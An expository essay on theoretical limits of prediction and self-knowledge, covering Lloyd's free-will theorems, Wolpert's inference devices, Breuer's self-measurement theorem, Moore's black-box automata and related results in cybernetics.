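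A program written to predict one particular decider can sometimes reach her decision in fewer steps than she does. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself, but this overhead comes from using a simulator that can handle any machine, which such a program doesn't need. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that if one machine prints a sequence within T steps, another prints it within T/2. The second machine packs two squares of tape into one and does two of the original steps at once. Repeating this gives T/4, T/8 and so on. A predictor built for one decider can use the same method, although it cannot shorten the time needed to read the problem. The speedup is partly a matter of how steps are counted, since each of the predictor's steps does more work.

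### Whether she has to simulate her whole deliberation

Lloyd draws the stronger conclusion that the decider herself can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the entire process that leads to it, but this doesn't follow from his proofs. Suppose decider 3 in the table has a program that answers yes to everything. Anyone who reads the program, including her, immediately knows all her decisions. Lloyd says in the same paper that some deciders are always predictable.

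The time hierarchy theorem does guarantee that some deciders are hard to predict. For suitable time limits T and U, there is a decider who always answers within U, but no method, even one designed for her, can produce all her answers within T. The theorem concerns her answers to infinitely many problems, so it doesn't make any one answer hard to predict, and we can't use it to determine whether a given person resembles her or decider 3.

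In Lloyd's own example, the person with a shortcut is his wife. For years they had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but she always knew what he would order. She presumably relied on her memory of earlier lunches, which takes much less computation than simulating a brain. Lloyd uses the story to show that a choice can be inscrutable to the chooser but not to others. However, he had been at the same lunches and could have made the same prediction without contradicting either of his theorems.

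Lloyd also considers universal deciders, who can simulate any decider, including themselves. No single program can correctly say what each of them will answer to a given problem, since some will never decide. This is again a claim about one method for the whole class. In Lloyd's construction, a decider answers a question about herself by running her own program, so if she has no deadline, her reply matches her decision whenever she reaches one.

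The same gap affects the test in Lloyd's title, which consists of four questions to ask oneself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, while anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that she has free will. But a program that simulates any decider on request, and answers yes to every problem it has to decide for itself, could truthfully answer yes to all four questions.

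A sound argument similar to Lloyd's doesn't require diagonalization. If some method reaches her answer much faster than she does, she could adopt it and decide faster. So a decision-maker who already uses the most efficient method can't foresee her answers much sooner by working from the same information. The hierarchy theorem adds that even the best method is slow for some series of problems. Whether ordinary human decisions are like this depends on facts about people that the theorem doesn't cover.

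The limit also applies to the number of computational steps, not to the time they take. If a decider takes a thousand steps in one second, a predictor that needs a million steps but performs a billion per second finishes in a millisecond. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than real time and tells her what she will decide before she has decided.

### Irreducible computation and the appearance of freedom

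The physicist Stephen Wolfram had already based an account of free will on the lack of shortcuts. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it will behave is essentially to carry out the computation. Most of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change colour at each step according to a fixed rule. If each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, there is a shortcut, because after a million steps the pattern has moved a million cells to the right. Other rules seem to have no shortcut. Under Rule 110, a cell will be black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless those two and the left-hand neighbour are all black. This rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

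A cell's colour two steps from now depends only on the present colours of five cells, so a table with 32 entries lets us skip every second row. This is the speed-up of Hartmanis and Stearns again. Irreducibility therefore has to mean that no large saving is possible, which is hard to define exactly. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, note that Wolfram gives no formal definition. They describe one by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, under which a function f is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes f(n) essentially has to compute f(1), …, f(n − 1) along the way. It is unclear how many functions meet this condition.

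*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects that irreducibility depends on the level of description. The motion of the air molecules in a room is very complicated, but the gas law pV = nRT relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. This is a good reason not to infer that nothing about the whole is predictable because its parts are complicated, and Lloyd's lunch order is another example. But the paper goes too far when it attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the relevant variables. There is no fast method for computing the sequences in the hierarchy theorem, whatever variables we choose.

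Wolfram suspects that the brain's behaviour is irreducible, and he believes that this explains the "apparent freedom of human will". In practice, Wolfram says, we think of a system as free mainly because we can't readily predict what it will do. (*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* goes further and claims that autonomy implies undecidability.)

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord accepts the explanation but denies that it shows anyone to be free. In his chapter of *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence*, edited by Zenil (2013), he imagines Bob, a Turing machine with one tape for perceiving and another for thinking. Alice knows all of Bob's rules but has no formula for his state at an arbitrary later time, so she can reasonably believe that he is free. Yet if she knows his state and input at one moment, she can work out his state at the next, and nothing in this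 sequence seems to be up to Bob. Similarly, a puppet doesn't have free will just because someone who doesn't know the show's choreography can't predict its pose at the start of the next act.

Bringsjord also believes that free will and determinism are incompatible, which compatibilists deny, but his puppet example doesn't depend on that belief. It only has to show that a system can be unpredictable to someone without being free. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also rejects unpredictability as the test of free will in AI systems. He would instead ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Lloyd, who sets out to explain why we feel free and leaves open whether we are.

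### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller try to use computation to draw conclusions about actual freedom. They start with John, an emotional cook who knows how to make thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan him and his apartment perfectly, put the data into a computer, and lock it in a safe. The computer later predicts his breakfast correctly. Krumm and Müller argue that whether the computer finished before or after John cooked shouldn't matter for his freedom, so the speed of prediction, which is central for Lloyd, is irrelevant.

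On this view, how the computer got the answer matters. If it found a shortcut that didn't involve John's memories, then John has reason to worry that those memories weren't the source of his choice. If every successful simulation has to contain some counterpart of the memories, then in a sense John was also in the safe, if we identify him with the structure of his thinking rather than with particular matter. A process has computational sourcehood if one can typically reproduce its outputs only by an almost exact step-by-step simulation of it, however long that takes.

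Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that every universal machine reproduces the output of most other machines by simulating them step by step. They show that a standard textbook universal machine works this way. At the end of each cycle of its operation, one can read the simulated machine's complete state from marked regions of the universal machine's tape.

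The conjecture can't hold for every machine T. For example, T might compute an enormous prime number, discard it and stop without printing anything. A universal machine can include a special check that recognises T, and endless variants of T with unused extra states, and then stop immediately without computing the prime. Krumm and Müller therefore ask only that the conjecture hold for a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines.

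They also need to say when one machine's states contain another's. The natural idea is that a simple read-out function should recover T's state from U's, but the choice of permitted functions causes trouble:

- If the only permitted function leaves the state unchanged, a machine can simulate only machines whose states match its own at every step.
- If every computable function that always gives an output is permitted, a clock that merely counts steps simulates everything. The function reads the input and the number t from the clock, and then runs T for t steps itself. Krumm and Müller prove that this works even with functions whose running time is only proportional to the size of the state they read.
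- If the functions must be simple in some stricter sense, encryption defeats them. A universal machine can keep T's working memory encrypted with a key that is very hard to compute, and decrypt only the one or two cells it needs at each step. No simple function could then recover T's full state.

The encryption argument is informal and depends on three assumptions that Krumm and Müller state explicitly. It also seems to count against their definition more than their idea, because the encrypting machine still goes through every step of T's computation. If T is John, the machine contains his memories in a form that is hard to read.

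Their last proposal drops simplicity and requires the read-out function to preserve structure, so that close states of T correspond to close states of U. The clock fails this requirement, at least on the most obvious measure of distance, because two states of T that differ in a single bit can correspond to clock states that are extremely far apart. But Krumm and Müller have no general definition of "close", and they suspect that the obvious measure is not the right one. They could not settle the conjecture in 2021, and the 2023 version still leaves open whether a satisfactory definition of computational sourcehood exists.

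Even a proof would be about universal machines, which must reproduce the output of every program on every input. Someone who only wants to predict John's breakfast needs much less, and might do quite well with a list of what he cooked on the same date in earlier years.

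## A predictor inside the universe it predicts

A fast enough computer can escape Lloyd's limit on predicting decisions with a deadline. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits that hold for a predictor of any speed and computing power. He starts from the fact that anyone who predicts, observes or remembers something about the universe is also part of it. A complete history of the universe therefore includes every question the predictor asks and every answer it gives.

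### Inference devices

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Any fact about the universe is then a function on U. For instance, the temperature in Greenwich at noon on a certain day is a function that gives one number for each history.

An inference device is a pair of functions on U, the setup X and the answer Y. X describes the device's configuration, including the question it has to answer. Y is "yes" or "no", and must take each value in at least one history.

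Let Γ be a function on U that takes at least two values. The device *weakly infers* Γ if it can reliably answer every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" More exactly, for each value γ there must be a possible setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the answer Y is "yes" if Γ = γ and "no" otherwise. Different questions may need different setups.

Observation, prediction and memory all fit this definition:

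- **Observation:** A nurse wants to know whether a patient's temperature is 38 degrees. X is her question and the way she has placed the thermometer, Y is the answer she reaches after reading it, and Γ is the temperature.
- **Prediction:** At nine o'clock a forecaster asks whether the sky will be cloudy at noon and loads the morning's measurements into a computer. X is the question and the loaded program, Y is her answer at eleven, and Γ is the state of the sky at noon.
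- **Memory:** In the evening a man asks whether he locked his door that morning and looks up a camera recording. X is his question and his search, Y is his conclusion, and Γ is what happened to the door.

The definition doesn't mention time, so any theorem about inference devices covers all three.

A universe with only four histories is enough to show how this works. Alice and Bob each have a device whose setup is the position of a switch.

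| History | Alice's switch | Bob's switch | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| b | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| c | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| d | 2 | 2 | no | yes |

Bob's device infers the position of Alice's switch. To find out whether her switch is at 1, he puts his own switch at 1, which leaves only histories a and c. His device outputs "yes" in a, where her switch is at 1, and "no" in c, where it is at 2. To find out whether her switch is at 2, he puts his own at 2, which leaves only b and d, and the output is correct in both.

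### Why a device cannot infer its own answer

The answer Y is a function on U with two values, so we can ask whether the device infers it. As with Ismael's yes-or-no screen, only the question "Is your answer no?" leads to a contradiction. To answer it correctly, the device needs a setup for which Y is "yes" in exactly those histories where Y is "no". Such a setup would occur in at least one history, and there Y would have to equal not-Y. So no such setup exists, and no device weakly infers its own answer.

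Suppose we ask Alice's device whether its answer is "no". With her switch at 1, it says "yes" in history a and "no" in history b. With her switch at 2, it says "yes" in c and "no" in d. All four answers are false, and adding more switch positions wouldn't help. The contradiction is the same as for the two-lamp machine, with the device's own answer in place of the lamp.

The question can also look as if it were about something else. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, imagines putting one to Laplace. Take every state of the universe at eleven o'clock in which Laplace is thinking "yes", and let the laws of physics carry these states forward to noon. Call the resulting set of states V. At nine o'clock we ask Laplace whether the universe will be outside V at noon. This seems to be a question about noon, but the universe will be outside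 V exactly if Laplace's answer at eleven is "no". He is therefore wrong whatever he answers. More time or a better computer won't help him, and neither will a program that already contains the correct answer. (The example assumes that the laws never turn a "yes" state and a "no" state into the same state at noon. Newton's laws satisfy this, because they can be run backwards.)

Laplace can't escape this limit by building a team of devices, even though another device may be able to infer what his can't. Wolpert points out that a team with an overseer that picks the right device for each question is itself a device, so there is also an answer that the team can't infer.

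The proof doesn't depend on how the device arrives at its answer, so it applies even to an oracle that could solve the halting problem, and it doesn't require chaos, quantum randomness or a limit on the speed of signals. The self-reference is only in the question, so the device doesn't have to contain a description of itself or run a copy of itself. Wolpert notes that his devices have no ability to refer to themselves.

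### Two devices that try to infer each other

Alice's device infers Bob's answer. With her switch at 1, the two devices give the same answer in both possible histories, so hers correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?" With her switch at 2, they give opposite answers in both, so hers correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?" Bob's device doesn't infer Alice's answer. Wherever he puts his switch, the two answers agree in one possible history and differ in the other, so he can't rely on his device to answer either question about hers.

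No redesign of Bob's device could fix this without breaking Alice's. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, and he proves that two distinguishable devices cannot weakly infer each other. If they could, Alice would have a setup that makes her answer the same as Bob's, and Bob would have a setup that makes his answer the opposite of Alice's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

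The proof depends on this independence. If Alice's and Bob's devices share a single switch, and their answers always agree when it is at 1 and always differ when it is at 2, then each device infers the other. Three devices can also infer each other in a circle, with Alice's inferring Bob's, Bob's inferring Carol's, and Carol's inferring Alice's. This can happen if each pair of switches is independent but the positions of two determine the third. If all three switches are independent, such a circle is also impossible.

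### Control and emulation

Wolpert extends the theory from predicting Γ to controlling it. A device *semi-controls* Γ if, for each value of Γ, it has a setup that forces Γ to take that value. To *control* Γ, it must also answer questions about Γ correctly. For each question, it needs one setup that makes the true answer "yes" and another that makes it "no", and it must give the true answer in both cases. Bob's device semi-controls Alice's answer, because she says "yes" whenever his switch is at 1 and "no" whenever it is at 2. But it doesn't control her answer, because his own answer doesn't reliably report hers.

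A device infers anything it controls, so no device can control its own answer, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The limit on self-control applies only to reporting the answer, not to setting it. For example, a device that answers "yes" or "no" according to which button someone presses semi-controls its own answer completely, but it can't truthfully answer the question "Is your answer no?"

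Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, which resembles the way a universal Turing machine runs any other machine on any input. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and every question about B's answer, some setup of A forces B into the given setup and makes A answer the question correctly.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent. Suppose Alice's and Bob's devices could. Bob would have a setup t that makes his answer the opposite of Alice's. Alice would have a setup that forces Bob's device into t and makes her answer the same as his. If Alice used her setup, the two answers would again have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

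A *universal device* strongly infers every other device under consideration and weakly infers every function under consideration. A universe can therefore contain at most one, a result Wolpert includes in what he jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". His summary says more loosely that no universe contains more than one strong inference device, but strong inference is common, since he also proves that every device strongly infers some other device. A universe may well have no universal device, and it has none if the functions under consideration include every device's own answer.

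Wolpert also treats a physical computer at two different times as two devices, one a copy of the other. A computer could therefore be universal at only one moment, and he shows that to be universal even then, it would need infinitely many possible setups.

### Devices that are usually right

All these theorems concern guaranteed answers. To measure how well a fallible device does, Wolpert assigns probabilities to the histories. The device's score on each question is its chance of a right answer minus its chance of a wrong one, using its best setup for that question. Its accuracy is the average of these scores. When the question is what another device answers, an accuracy of 1 means the device is always right, and 0 means it does no better than a coin toss. If the four histories in the table are equally likely, Alice's device has accuracy 1 about Bob's answer, and Bob's device has accuracy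 0 about hers.

Wolpert proves that the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4 if each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are statistically independent. Alice and Bob can reach this bound if their answers agree only when both switches are at 1. With its switch at 2, each device is always right about whether the other says "no", which scores 1. With its switch at 1, it is right half the time about whether the other says "yes", which scores 0. These scores average to an accuracy of 1/2 for each device. Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product of two quantities, but he acknowledges that his theory can't yet express Heisenberg's principle because it has no measure of distance or time.

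The figure of 1/4 depends on each device having only two setups. The devices conflict only when one has to match the other while the other has to differ from it. If each device has n equally likely setups and reserves one for each question, this conflict arises for a given question only 1/n of the time, so both devices can reach an accuracy of 1 − 1/n. With two setups this gives Wolpert's 1/2 each, but with ten it gives 0.9 each, which raises the product to 0.81.

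The bound also disappears if the setups are merely distinguishable, meaning that every combination of setups is possible. Two distinguishable devices can't both be infallible about each other, but Wolpert shows that both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1 if some combinations are very unlikely. For example, suppose both switches are at 1 in 94% of cases and each of the other three combinations occurs in 2%. If Alice's and Bob's answers agree only when both switches are at 1, both accuracies are about 0.98.

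### From inference to knowledge

Weak inference requires very little. A device's correct answer counts even if the device reaches it by accident. A device can also infer the colour of the sky without ever identifying it. It can do this if, for each colour, it has a setup that occurs only when the sky is some other colour, and it then answers "no" to the question of whether the sky is the given colour.

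In 2017 Wolpert therefore added conditions. A device *physically knows* that Γ = γ over a set W of histories if it weakly infers Γ and, within W, its setup for "Is Γ equal to γ?" produces "yes" and its setups for all other values produce "no". So Bob knows that the sky is blue if he would say "yes" to blue and "no" to green and grey, and if his method would also have given correct answers under a different sky. A rock on the Moon gets warm in sunlight, but it doesn't know that it is in sunlight, because it can't answer questions.

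Physical knowledge requires weak inference, so the earlier limits also apply to knowledge. For every device, there is a function whose value it does not know in any set of histories. Of two distinguishable devices, at least one never knows the other's answer.

A device can physically know a fact without physically knowing everything that follows from it. Many standard theories of knowledge don't allow this, so they imply that anyone who is told the product of two huge primes also knows the primes. Wolpert's counterexample is a thermometer set to check whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. A reading of "yes" implies that the temperature is above freezing, but the thermometer reads "no" at both five degrees and minus five, so this setup can't be used to infer whether the temperature is above freezing. If no other setup can be used either, the thermometer can physically know that the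 temperature is ten degrees without physically knowing that it is above freezing. This gap comes from what the instrument can distinguish and would exist even if the instrument were outside the universe.

### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969, the mathematician William Lawvere described the form that diagonal arguments share. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026) gives a version of his theorem for sets. Let A be a set and B a set of possible outputs, and let each element a of A stand for a function fₐ from A to B. If every function from A to B is one of these fₐ, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point.

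To prove this, take any rule g and define h by h(a) = g(fₐ(a)). Since h is a function from A to B, it appears in the family, say as f_c. Applying it to c gives f_c(c) = g(f_c(c)), so g leaves f_c(c) unchanged.

Now let B contain only "yes" and "no", and let g swap them. Then g has no fixed point, so no such family can contain every yes-or-no function on A. This is Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than elements. For example, if A has four elements, it has 16 yes-or-no functions but only four elements to stand for them.

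The function h is also the flipped diagonal in Lloyd's table of deciders, and the contrary program in the halting proof works the same way. In these cases the family already leaves out some functions, because programs can't compute them all. The contradiction requires only that h belong to the family, which is why the contrary program must be able to run the supposed decider. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) applies Lawvere's theorem to machines with limited resources and concludes that such a machine cannot simulate itself within its own time limit.

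Ruffini and Castaldo trace both of Wolpert's main results to the fact that negation has no fixed point. A device that could infer its own answer would need an answer equal to its own negation. If two devices inferred each other, one could copy the other's answer while the other reversed it, and each answer would again have to equal its own negation. This is correct, but Wolpert's proofs need less than Lawvere's theorem. The definition of inference already requires the device to answer the negated question, so the proofs don't have to construct a function like h, and four histories are enough.

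*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* turns Wolpert's abstract limit into a concrete experiment. For any fixed prediction program with a stated time limit, it constructs an experiment whose recorded bit the program predicts wrongly, even though the program receives a full description of the experiment's controls, settings and readout rule. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, so it needs assumptions that Wolpert had dropped. The predictor must be a program, and the class of experiments must include one that responds to that program's output.

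### How much prediction remains possible

Wolpert says that his theorems prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense", and they can rule out very little. Suppose we give Alice's device a switch with four positions, one for each history in the table, and leave its answers as they are. Of the yes-or-no functions on the four histories, 14 take both values. The device now infers all of these except its own answer and the negation of that answer. Any other function matches the device's answer in at least one history and differs from it in another, and the switch has a position for each of those histories.

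This device would be useless as a forecaster, because setting its switch fixes the entire history. Wolpert uses a similar construction to prove that for every function there is some device that infers it. So the theorems don't show that the rest of the universe is predictable in practice. Whether someone can forecast next week's weather depends on the physics of the atmosphere, the available measurements and the computer, which the theorems don't cover.

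The proofs also assume that a device must answer every question about Γ, including the negated one. Wolpert calls this requirement "seemingly innocuous" and argues that anyone who has really observed something can answer such questions. But suppose Alice and Bob both read the same thermometer and say "yes" whenever it is above zero. Their answers always match, so anyone who hears one knows what the other says. If matching were enough for inference, each would infer the other, and every device would infer itself.

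Wolpert considers a definition of this kind, in which the user can choose how to interpret the device's answer, but rejects it because it doesn't settle in advance what an answer means. Requiring a fixed meaning is reasonable if "yes" always has to mean yes, but it shows that the theorems limit what a device can answer correctly more than what someone can learn from it. If a device answers "yes" to "Is your answer no?", the answer is false, but everyone who hears it knows what the device's answer is.

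Wolpert suggests that his result has implications for free will like those of Lloyd's, whether people have less computing power than a Turing machine or more. His result is more general in this respect, but it shows less. Lloyd's theorems concern predicting decisions of every kind, while Wolpert's shows only that a person can't correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether that answer will be "no". She may still know what she will order for lunch, unless she is determined to order something other than what she says she will. Wolpert rejects MacKay's claim that a prediction can't take account of its effect on the person who hears it. He points to adaptive control theory, in which engineers routinely calculate what a controller should do while allowing for the effects of its own actions.

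## An observer that measures the system it belongs to

Wolpert's limit depends on a question that contradicts its own answer. A physical observer also cannot answer some ordinary questions about a system it belongs to. For example, suppose a scientist tries to determine the state of everything in her laboratory, including herself. The rest of the laboratory can change while she stays exactly the same, in which case her state does not record the change. This limit combines self-reference with missing information and requires no assumptions about computation.

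### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it evolves deterministically or partly by chance.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* explains, Breuer represents a measurement by a map. For any set of states that the observer might be in after the measurement, the map gives the states of the whole system that are compatible with this. In the classical case, the argument needs only two assumptions:

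- The observer is a proper part of the system, so at least two states of the whole agree about the observer and differ elsewhere.
- What the observer can infer about the whole at a given moment depends only on the observer's own state at that moment.

If an observer's own state is the same in two states of the whole system, its record is also the same, so the observer cannot tell the two apart. Mayburov (2000), in *Quantum Measurements, Information and Dual States Representations*, attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), at least one such indistinguishable pair exists for every non-trivial observer and system.

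Suppose the observer is a circuit with two bits of memory, and the only other thing in the system is a lamp. The circuit has four states and the lamp has two, so the system has eight. Each state of the circuit is compatible with two states of the system, one with the lamp on and one with it off, so the circuit's state can narrow eight possibilities to two, but never to one. A third bit of memory doesn't help, because the circuit then has eight states but the system has sixteen.

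The circuit can still learn about the lamp. Suppose a light sensor copies the lamp's state into the circuit's first bit. Immediately afterwards, only four of the eight states are possible, and the circuit's state determines which one the system is in. But this inference relies on the background knowledge that the sensor has just worked. If the lamp then burns out, the circuit's state stays the same and its record is wrong. The theorem only rules out distinguishing all eight states from the circuit's state alone, so the circuit can be right about the lamp whenever the sensor works.

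The counting argument works only for finite systems, since an infinite part can have as many states as the whole. Suppose the circuit can store a whole number n of any size, and let r be 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The circuit can record the state of the whole, itself included, by replacing n with 2n + r. If the new number is 5, then n was 2 and the lamp was on. But writing this record changes the circuit. The whole is now in the state (5, 1), and the number 5 alone doesn't exclude (5, 0). The circuit therefore has a complete record of the earlier state, which is consistent with Breuer's theorem because the theorem is about present states.

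In quantum physics, two entangled particles can have different joint states that look identical to anyone who measures only one of the particles, because the states differ only in how the results for the two particles match. Breuer concludes that an observer cannot measure all the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. A second observer with access to both the first observer and the outside system can measure these correlations.

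*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to reach a similar conclusion about an observer that tries to establish whether it observes some property of itself perfectly. One step of the proof doesn't seem to follow, because it treats a state that tests for imperfect observation as if the state itself were imperfect. The conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe its own state doesn't depend on this step, because Wolpert's theorem already shows that an observer can't reliably report its own answer. Aerts accepts that a second observer could check the first, but points out that the second would have the same problem observing itself.

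### Moore's black boxes

An observer outside a system can't always identify its state either. In 1956 Edward Moore studied machines that an experimenter can examine only by pressing buttons and watching the output. *Automata* (Calude and Calude, 2002) describes his example, which has four states and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1.

| State | Output | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
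| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter has this table and wants to know which state the machine started in. If the output is 1, it started in state 4. Otherwise it started in state 1, 2 or 3, and the experimenter has to press something:

- Button 0 takes the machine to state 4 from both state 1 and state 3. Whatever the experimenter presses next, the outputs will be the same in both cases.
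- Button 1 takes the machine to state 3 from both state 1 and state 2, so no later output can separate those two.

For any two states, some experiment can tell them apart. Pressing button 0 distinguishes state 1 from state 2, for example, because only state 1 leads to an output of 1. But no single experiment identifies the starting state in every case, because the first press always erases some information about that state. Calude and Calude compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though they note that here one could find the state by opening the machine.

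The limit also disappears if the experimenter has enough identical copies of the machine, as *Computational universes* points out, because each experiment can use a fresh copy. In Moore's example, two copies in the same starting state are enough, since the experimenter can press 0 on one and 1 on the other.

Moore also considered an experimenter who doesn't have the table. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) quotes his result that, for any machine and any set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would give a different result in some further experiment. Suppose a lamp switches on and off with alternate presses of a button for a thousand presses. A machine with two states would do this, but so would a much larger machine that jams on press 1,001. Finite observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a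 maximum.

This second result depends on the experimenter knowing nothing about the machine's size. If the experimenter knows that a one-button machine has at most n states, 2n consecutive outputs are enough to determine all later ones, because two machines of that size that produce the same 2n outputs also produce the same outputs from then on.

### A system that experiments on itself

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) extend Moore's reasoning to systems that observe themselves. They divide a finite universe into a system S and its environment E, and assume that the two interact weakly enough for each to have its own internal state (in quantum terms, they are not entangled). All information between S and E passes through a boundary, modeled as a row of N quantum bits. S and E take turns setting these bits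 for the other to read. The boundary has far fewer possible states than either S or E.

Bits mean nothing without a standard of comparison, just as a length in metres means nothing without a metre stick. This standard has to be a physical object, so Fields and colleagues call it a quantum reference frame. In their model, it works like a measuring instrument inside S that reads some of the boundary bits and gives a result, and it can also write to the boundary. They argue that building any instrument of interest takes more bits than the instrument reads.

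Their Theorem 1 has four clauses:

1. S cannot use an instrument Q to determine Q's own size, how many boundary bits Q reads, or Q's complete input-output behaviour.
2. S cannot use Q to determine these things about any other instrument in S.
3. S cannot use Q to determine the size or input-output behaviour of any instrument in another system.
4. If S consists of two separate parts, neither part can use its instruments to determine the size or input-output behaviour of the other's.

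The proof of the first clause is a counting argument. Q has more internal bits than it reads, so it can't read enough bits to count them all. By this argument, S can't determine how many boundary bits Q reads without knowing Q's size, and so can't determine Q's complete behaviour. The second clause holds because Q can't access all the bits that the other instrument reads. The last two hold because at least part of what S would need to inspect lies beyond a boundary.

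The counting argument supports a weaker conclusion than the first clause seems to state. An instrument that reads eight bits can receive any number from 0 to 255, so if it has 200 internal bits, it could read a label giving its size as 200. But it can't check whether the label is right by inspecting all 200 bits at once. If it inspects them eight at a time, Moore's second result applies, because there might always be more bits that it hasn't found. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a limit on what a system can verify about itself by observation than as a limit on what it can correctly represent. Fields and colleagues similarly conclude that systems can have models of themselves, but can neither build them from observation alone nor test them by observation, so such models can only be heuristic.

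According to Fields and colleagues, the theorem follows from Moore's for any classical system. The first two clauses apply his result to experiments that an observer performs on itself, and the other two apply it to experiments on something at least partly external, as Moore intended. Fields and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem to argue that S could not in general determine an instrument's behaviour even if it had the instrument's program. That doesn't follow, because they assume S is finite, and undecidability doesn't apply to finite machines. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use Rice's theorem, so nothing else depends on this argument.

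Fields and colleagues derive three corollaries:

- **No targeted control:** One component of a system cannot act on another specifically to turn one of its instruments into a different instrument of the first component's choosing.
- **No detection of context shifts:** One component cannot detect the changes of context that alter another's instruments. It may notice from statistics that the other's behaviour depends on context, but it cannot determine what counts as a different context for the other.
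- **Incomplete models:** Every physical system can receive some inputs that its model doesn't predict, and adding instruments or supervising layers cannot make the model complete.

For the third corollary, they argue that perfect prediction would require S and E to share their reference frames, which would entangle them so that they were no longer two separate systems. They compare the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the similarity is loose, since nothing in their proof corresponds to Gödel's self-referring sentence. The corollary still allows predictions to be correct. For example, a clock can correctly predict every tick it receives from another clock, but it can't establish from those ticks that the other clock will never stop.

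They expect neural networks to invent some of their explanations of their own behaviour, as people do. In the psychological work they cite, people asked to explain their behaviour relied on shared theories about its causes instead of on the actual causes.

### From incomplete self-knowledge to self-control

Fields and colleagues infer from the first corollary that the components of a system can act on each other but cannot deterministically control each other. Their one-step proof is that a component cannot determine which instrument another has, so it cannot act specifically to change that instrument into a different one.

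An example in the same paper shows the flaw in this step. During training, a neural network alternates between processing data and adjusting its connections, and a separate component switches it between the two modes. In the model's terms, this component selects which of two instruments the network uses. Fields and colleagues point out that the component has no access to the network's architecture or function, and could be a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Yet the flip-flop switches the network's mode every time. The circuit's designer knew what the switch would do, but the switch works without containing that knowledge. So the corollary can only rule out control that depends on first identifying the other component's instruments.

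Moore's automaton also shows that someone can control a machine completely without learning its starting state. The experimenter notes the output and presses button 1. If the first output was 1, the machine is now in state 2. If it was 0, the machine is now in state 3 if the output is still 0, and in state 4 if it has changed to 1. In each case, the experimenter knows the present state and can use the table to steer the machine to any other. Pressing button 1 takes the machine to state 3 from both state 1 and state 2, which makes those two starting states impossible to distinguish but helps with control.

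A thermostat is part of the room whose temperature it regulates, so by Breuer's theorem it can't distinguish all the room's states. It registers only whether the air around its sensor is below, say, 20 degrees, and turns the heater on or off accordingly. An enormous number of arrangements of the air molecules require the same action, so the thermostat doesn't have to tell them apart.

Two classic results in cybernetics, the study of regulation and control, describe what a regulator needs. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, concerns how many responses it needs. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. Some response must then deal with at least D/R disturbances, so at least D/R different outcomes remain. With eight disturbances and four responses, the regulator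 can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than two. But if many disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response, as they do for the thermostat, the regulator needs far fewer responses than there are disturbances. Fields and colleagues place their own theorem in the tradition of Ashby's law.

The other result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is good in their sense if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. By "model" they mean only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state. The function can give the same response to billions of states, so the theorem allows a regulator to contain very little information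 about the system.

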